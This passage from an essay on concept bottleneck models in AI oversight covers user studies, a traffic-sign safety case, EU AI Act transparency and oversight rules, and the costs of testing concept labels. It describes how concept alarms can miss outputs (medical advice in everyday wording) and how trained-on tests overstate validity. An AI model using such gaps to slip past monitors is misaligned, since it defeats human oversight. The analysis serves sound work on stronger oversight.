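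The best result for concepts comes from the emails the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer were right on 55% of these, while people who could also read the concepts were right on 68%. The concepts seem to have helped people notice wrong answers, even though the email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were the more subjective of the two sets.

This result did not appear with the birds. The published averages imply that people correctly identified roughly 69% of the misclassified birds without help, 55% when they saw only the model's answer, 50% when they saw the answer and concepts, and 60% when they could also edit the concepts. None of these differences was significant, and each person saw only two such birds, but the results give no sign that reading the concepts protected people from the model's errors.

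Excluding people who never edited a concept raised the editing group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but they doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails.

The studies didn't vary how accurate the concepts were, so they can't show how valid a concept layer has to be before it helps. In the bird task, the researchers also chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, which an overseer can't count on. People who edited concepts rated the model's ability to outperform a novice lower than the answer-only group did, which is some sign that they noticed mistakes. A more direct test would give everyone the same answers but randomly vary how many of the displayed concepts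 were wrong.

### Concepts in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) proposed using a CBM in the safety case for a car that hands control to its driver at roadworks. The car has to recognise roadwork signs, and missing one is the dangerous error.

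A requirement such as "roadwork signs shall be detected" doesn't specify what the model should look for, so the researchers broke it down into concepts. The model must find a high enough share of the signs, and it must detect the white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol on those signs often enough. An engineer can then trace a failure to a particular requirement.

The model, trained on 43 types of German traffic signs with 43 concepts and hard units, averaged 97.3% accuracy over 50 training runs. An ordinary network averaged 99.1%, so the concept model made nearly three times as many errors. The best version misclassified a single roadwork sign. Its construction-symbol unit had output "absent", and the model called the sign a yield sign, which is also white and triangular with a red border. An ordinary network would not have shown that the error came from a missed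 symbol.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues also checked whether the model's concepts and answers were right on 12,630 test images. The model got every concept right on 12,288 images and answered all of those correctly. It got at least one concept wrong on the other 342 but still answered 57 of them correctly. They regard cases like those 57 as a warning that the model's explanations may not be trustworthy.

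The perfect record on the 12,288 images is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers assigned concepts to each type of sign, not to each image, and gave every type its own combination. The label predictor receives only zeros and ones, so it must give images with the same predicted concepts the same label. Once it has learned the 43 combinations, it will always give the right label when all the concepts are right. The encoder could get every concept right by recognising the type of sign and outputting the concepts assigned to that type, as with the voted bird labels. High recall for "construction symbol" therefore doesn't show that the unit responds to the symbol.

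They also propose rules for detecting errors while the car is driving. For instance, the model should predict exactly one main colour, one shape and at most one border colour. One misclassified image broke two of the rules. But the missed roadwork sign would have passed them all, because its predicted concepts were exactly those of a yield sign. An icy-road warning that the model classified as "keep right" would also have passed. Seven of its concepts were wrong, but blue, round and an arrow are consistent with each other. The rules detect contradictions between concepts, and mistaking one real sign for another may not produce any.

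A stronger safety case would include edited images. An engineer could replace the construction symbol with another warning symbol and leave the triangle and border unchanged. The construction unit should switch off, the unit for the new symbol should switch on, and the others should stay the same. Road signs have a fixed design, so these edits should be easier to make than giving a bird new wings. If the safety case covers rain, darkness or dirty signs, the engineer would also have to repeat the test in those conditions.

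### What European law and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act has rules on interpreting "high-risk" systems, but neither of the two main articles on the subject specifies a test of whether an explanation is accurate. Article 13, as published by the European Commission, requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. When appropriate, they must report its performance for specific groups of people.

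The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires the system's design to enable the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These articles arguably require evidence for concept names implicitly. If a provider offers a concept layer as the tool for interpreting a system, and the concept labeled "bone spurs" partly measures age, a radiologist who follows the label will misinterpret the output. The provider could reply that it has reported the system's accuracy and supplied an interpretation tool, which is what the text explicitly mentions. The articles don't settle how much evidence the tool itself needs.

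Article 14 gives particular weight to risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists data governance, accuracy and robustness among those requirements. Overseers will therefore often need concept labels when the other safeguards have failed, and these may be unusual cases in which the labels are also less reliable.

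These obligations don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The dates reflect amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to write detailed rules. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it can presume they comply with the obligations it covers.

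The most relevant standard here is the draft European standard on human oversight, which the German standards institute DIN has published in English as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its contents list includes clauses on alarms that trigger human intervention, tools for interpreting outputs, and testing for automation bias. No heading mentions testing whether the interpretation tools are accurate, although a clause could still require it. DIN invited public comments until 7 October 2026. If the final version does not require this testing, a provider could follow the standard while giving overseers misleading concept labels.

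EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act. It wants explanations to suit the safety context and says that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough by itself.

### Objections to mandatory tests

Some concepts have no agreed true value to test against. People can check whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but they may disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone". Comparing two versions of a text is sometimes easier than labelling either one, but this doesn't always solve the problem. Another experiment in *Decodability Is Not Validity* tested the concept of toxicity with edits that swapped the religious or sexual identity mentioned in a comment. Both judges accepted only 13% of the edits in one set and 29% in another.

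This is a reason to test the definition before the unit. If trained raters with written instructions can't agree on which replies give "medical advice", a reviewer won't know what the alarm means. The developer could use a narrower name, such as "tells the user to start, stop or change a medicine". If raters still disagree, the unit may still be useful for exploring the model's behaviour, but nobody should rely on it as an alarm.

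The work required is a more serious objection for large vocabularies. Suppose testing one concept against one nuisance takes 59 texts with the concept but not the nuisance, and 59 with the nuisance but not the concept. Testing all 33,000 concepts in Steerling-8B this way would take about 3.9 million texts. At a minute each, checking them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. Language models can write and judge most of the edits, as they did in Klein's experiments, but people still need to check a sample of their judgements.

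But most of those concepts will never trigger an alarm or appear in a safety case. Testing 20 alarm concepts the same way would take about 40 hours per nuisance. For concepts that people only read, an evaluator could test a random sample. If 30 out of 300 failed, the failure rate for the whole vocabulary would probably be between 7% and 14%. The sample wouldn't show whether any particular untested label was accurate, so the interface should mark which labels have passed a test.

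A unit can pass every planned test and still depend on something nobody thought to vary. Klein acknowledges this, and recommends naming the plausible nuisances and treating a pass as necessary for validity but not proof of it. For alarms, reviewers can also check a random sample of unflagged replies, which doesn't require guessing the nuisance. In the invented example, about 4.9% of the unflagged replies contained medical advice after the new users arrived. A reviewer who read 300 of them would find about 15 misses and could then look for what they had in common. Very rare concepts would require a much larger sample.

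Tests also lose some of their value when developers train on them. If a developer trains the "medical advice" unit on texts with the drug names removed, the unit may learn to ignore drug names but still depend on phrases like "ask your doctor". Passing the drug-name test would then be little evidence that it ignores other nuisances. Similarly, Verghese and colleagues trained and tested their penalty on random corrections, so its success is weaker evidence that it would work on corrections people would choose.

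Developers should still train on such texts if that improves the unit, as balanced training texts improved Klein's probes. But the final test should then use different edits and some different nuisances, preferably chosen by someone outside the development team. An evaluator who reuses the same test after every failed attempt will eventually pass a model partly by luck, so each retest also needs new examples.

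The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that an imperfect concept layer may be better than none.

The people who read concepts for misclassified emails did better than those who saw only the answer, although nobody had run the table's tests on those concepts. A rule banning every untested concept display could have removed that benefit.

For reading and correcting, the fair comparison is with what overseers would otherwise have, usually the answer alone. A developer could show that people make better decisions with the concepts than without them, and present the labels as fallible hints. The comparison should include the drawbacks of the concept layer itself, such as the extra errors on traffic signs.

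The same leniency would be risky for an alarm that replaces another safeguard. If the company used to review a random tenth of all replies and now reviews only the flagged ones, reviewers using the vocabulary version will never see nearly all the advice given in everyday words. Adding an imperfect alarm to the random reviews can hardly make oversight worse, unless it makes the reviewers less careful. The case for mandatory tests is therefore strongest where an organisation plans to drop another check because it trusts a concept's name.
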